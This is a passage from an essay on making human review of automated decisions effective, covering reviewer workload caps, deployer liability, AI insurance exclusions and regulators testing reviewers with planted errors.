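The wait is the weakest part of Naito's proposal. It burdens disabled people and those who live far away, and Naito offers it only to show that such a design is possible. It also wouldn't deter valuable submissions. If a patent is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the submission.

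In Naito's simulation, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. The inputs are assumptions, and the advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to evade the score within about six years. Naito concedes that applicants using AI might learn to do so in only one or two. A simple limit on submissions per person is more reliable, since it never does worse than adding capacity alone as long as running it takes nothing away from review.

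The cap keeps review careful, but the wait can still be long. In the tenth year of the median simulation, half of the demand exceeds capacity even with the full design, compared with 82% if the institution only adds capacity.

Most deployers don't need the score or the waiting, because they can tell their own agents to stop. The cap on each reviewer's workload is more useful to them. Naito would use records of how error rates change with workload to set the cap below the point where errors start to rise. A law could require any deployer that relies on human review to do the same, which would fill the gap in the last column of the table.

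### Making the deployer pay

Liability leaves the choice of check to the deployer and raises its share of the loss. When a rival skips the clerk's check, the furniture company runs the check only if it has to pay at least 33% of the damage. Even with full liability, it still skips the check if only one customer in four notices the mistake and files a claim, because it then pays only 25% of the damage on average.

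A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, suggests how small a share of the harm a deployer can bear. The plaintiffs say the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the contract claims proceed, since the insurance documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to the complaint, more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, an insurer that paid in full for every successful appeal would still bear almost none of the harm.

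Deployers can't escape liability by blaming the software. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The ICO has similarly warned that companies remain responsible for personal data when AI acts by itself (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

The legal standard also affects which kind of review saves a company money. If the company must compensate every victim, review saves money only by preventing mistakes. If it is liable only when it was careless, a tidy record of approvals can help its defence even if the reviewer caught nothing. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely an overseer followed the system's instructions will matter when a system causes harm. Courts could give companies less reason to rely on approval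 records by asking for evidence of what the reviewer catches.

Liability also fails to deter a deployer that can't pay. If the $2 million contract error would bankrupt a furniture company, the risk of a larger judgment gives it no more reason to wait.

### What insurers will cover

An insurer can cover such a loss, but insurance can also weaken the reason to check. If the furniture company pays the same premium whatever it does, it saves $5.30 per quote by dismissing the clerk. The insurer therefore has to know how good the check is, because the expected loss per quote is $4 with the careful clerk and about $17.30 with the careless one. An insurer that accepts a log of approvals as proof of care, and charges both companies $4 per quote, loses more than $13 on average on every quote the careless clerk reads.

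Some insurers have responded by refusing the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for claims arising from any use of AI under several kinds of professional and management policies. Such exclusions don't reward careful deployers with lower premiums, but they leave deployers with the whole liability, which encourages checking as long as the deployer could afford to pay a claim.

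Other insurers measure performance. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses the system before covering it. A policy for human review could work the same way, with a premium based on the reviewers' tested detection rate.

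Of the three approaches, insurance with this kind of testing rewards effective review most directly, because the insurer loses money if it mistakes approvals for careful review, but it is also the least common. Liability that doesn't require proof of carelessness is the next most direct, but only where victims notice the harm and the deployer can pay. Mandates as now written mostly reward record-keeping. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

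### What a regulator could measure

Regulators could make mandates reward effective review by measuring it. The time spent on each case is the easiest measure to collect, since the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Very short times can expose rubber-stamping, as they did at Cigna, but a median of five minutes doesn't prove that reviewers were careful. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and probably will if the regulator sets a minimum time.

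Rejection rates are also easy to collect, but like approval rates, they don't show whether reviewers are careless or the system is good. Requiring a minimum rejection rate would be worse, because reviewers would reject harmless cases to meet it. The share of decisions reversed on appeal is more informative, although it reveals little about people who never appeal.

Planted errors measure detection directly, and a small test can expose a very weak reviewer. Suppose a regulator plants 20 errors and requires reviewers to catch at least ten. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would fail less than once in 1,000 tests, and one who catches 13.6% would pass about once in 10,000. At three minutes per error, the test would take an hour. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70% would take a few hundred planted errors.

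The regulator should choose which errors to plant, since a deployer would be tempted to pick obvious ones. It should also spread them over ordinary working days, at the usual workload, because a reviewer who knows about the test will read more carefully. It also needs to count how many correct cases the same reviewers reject, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
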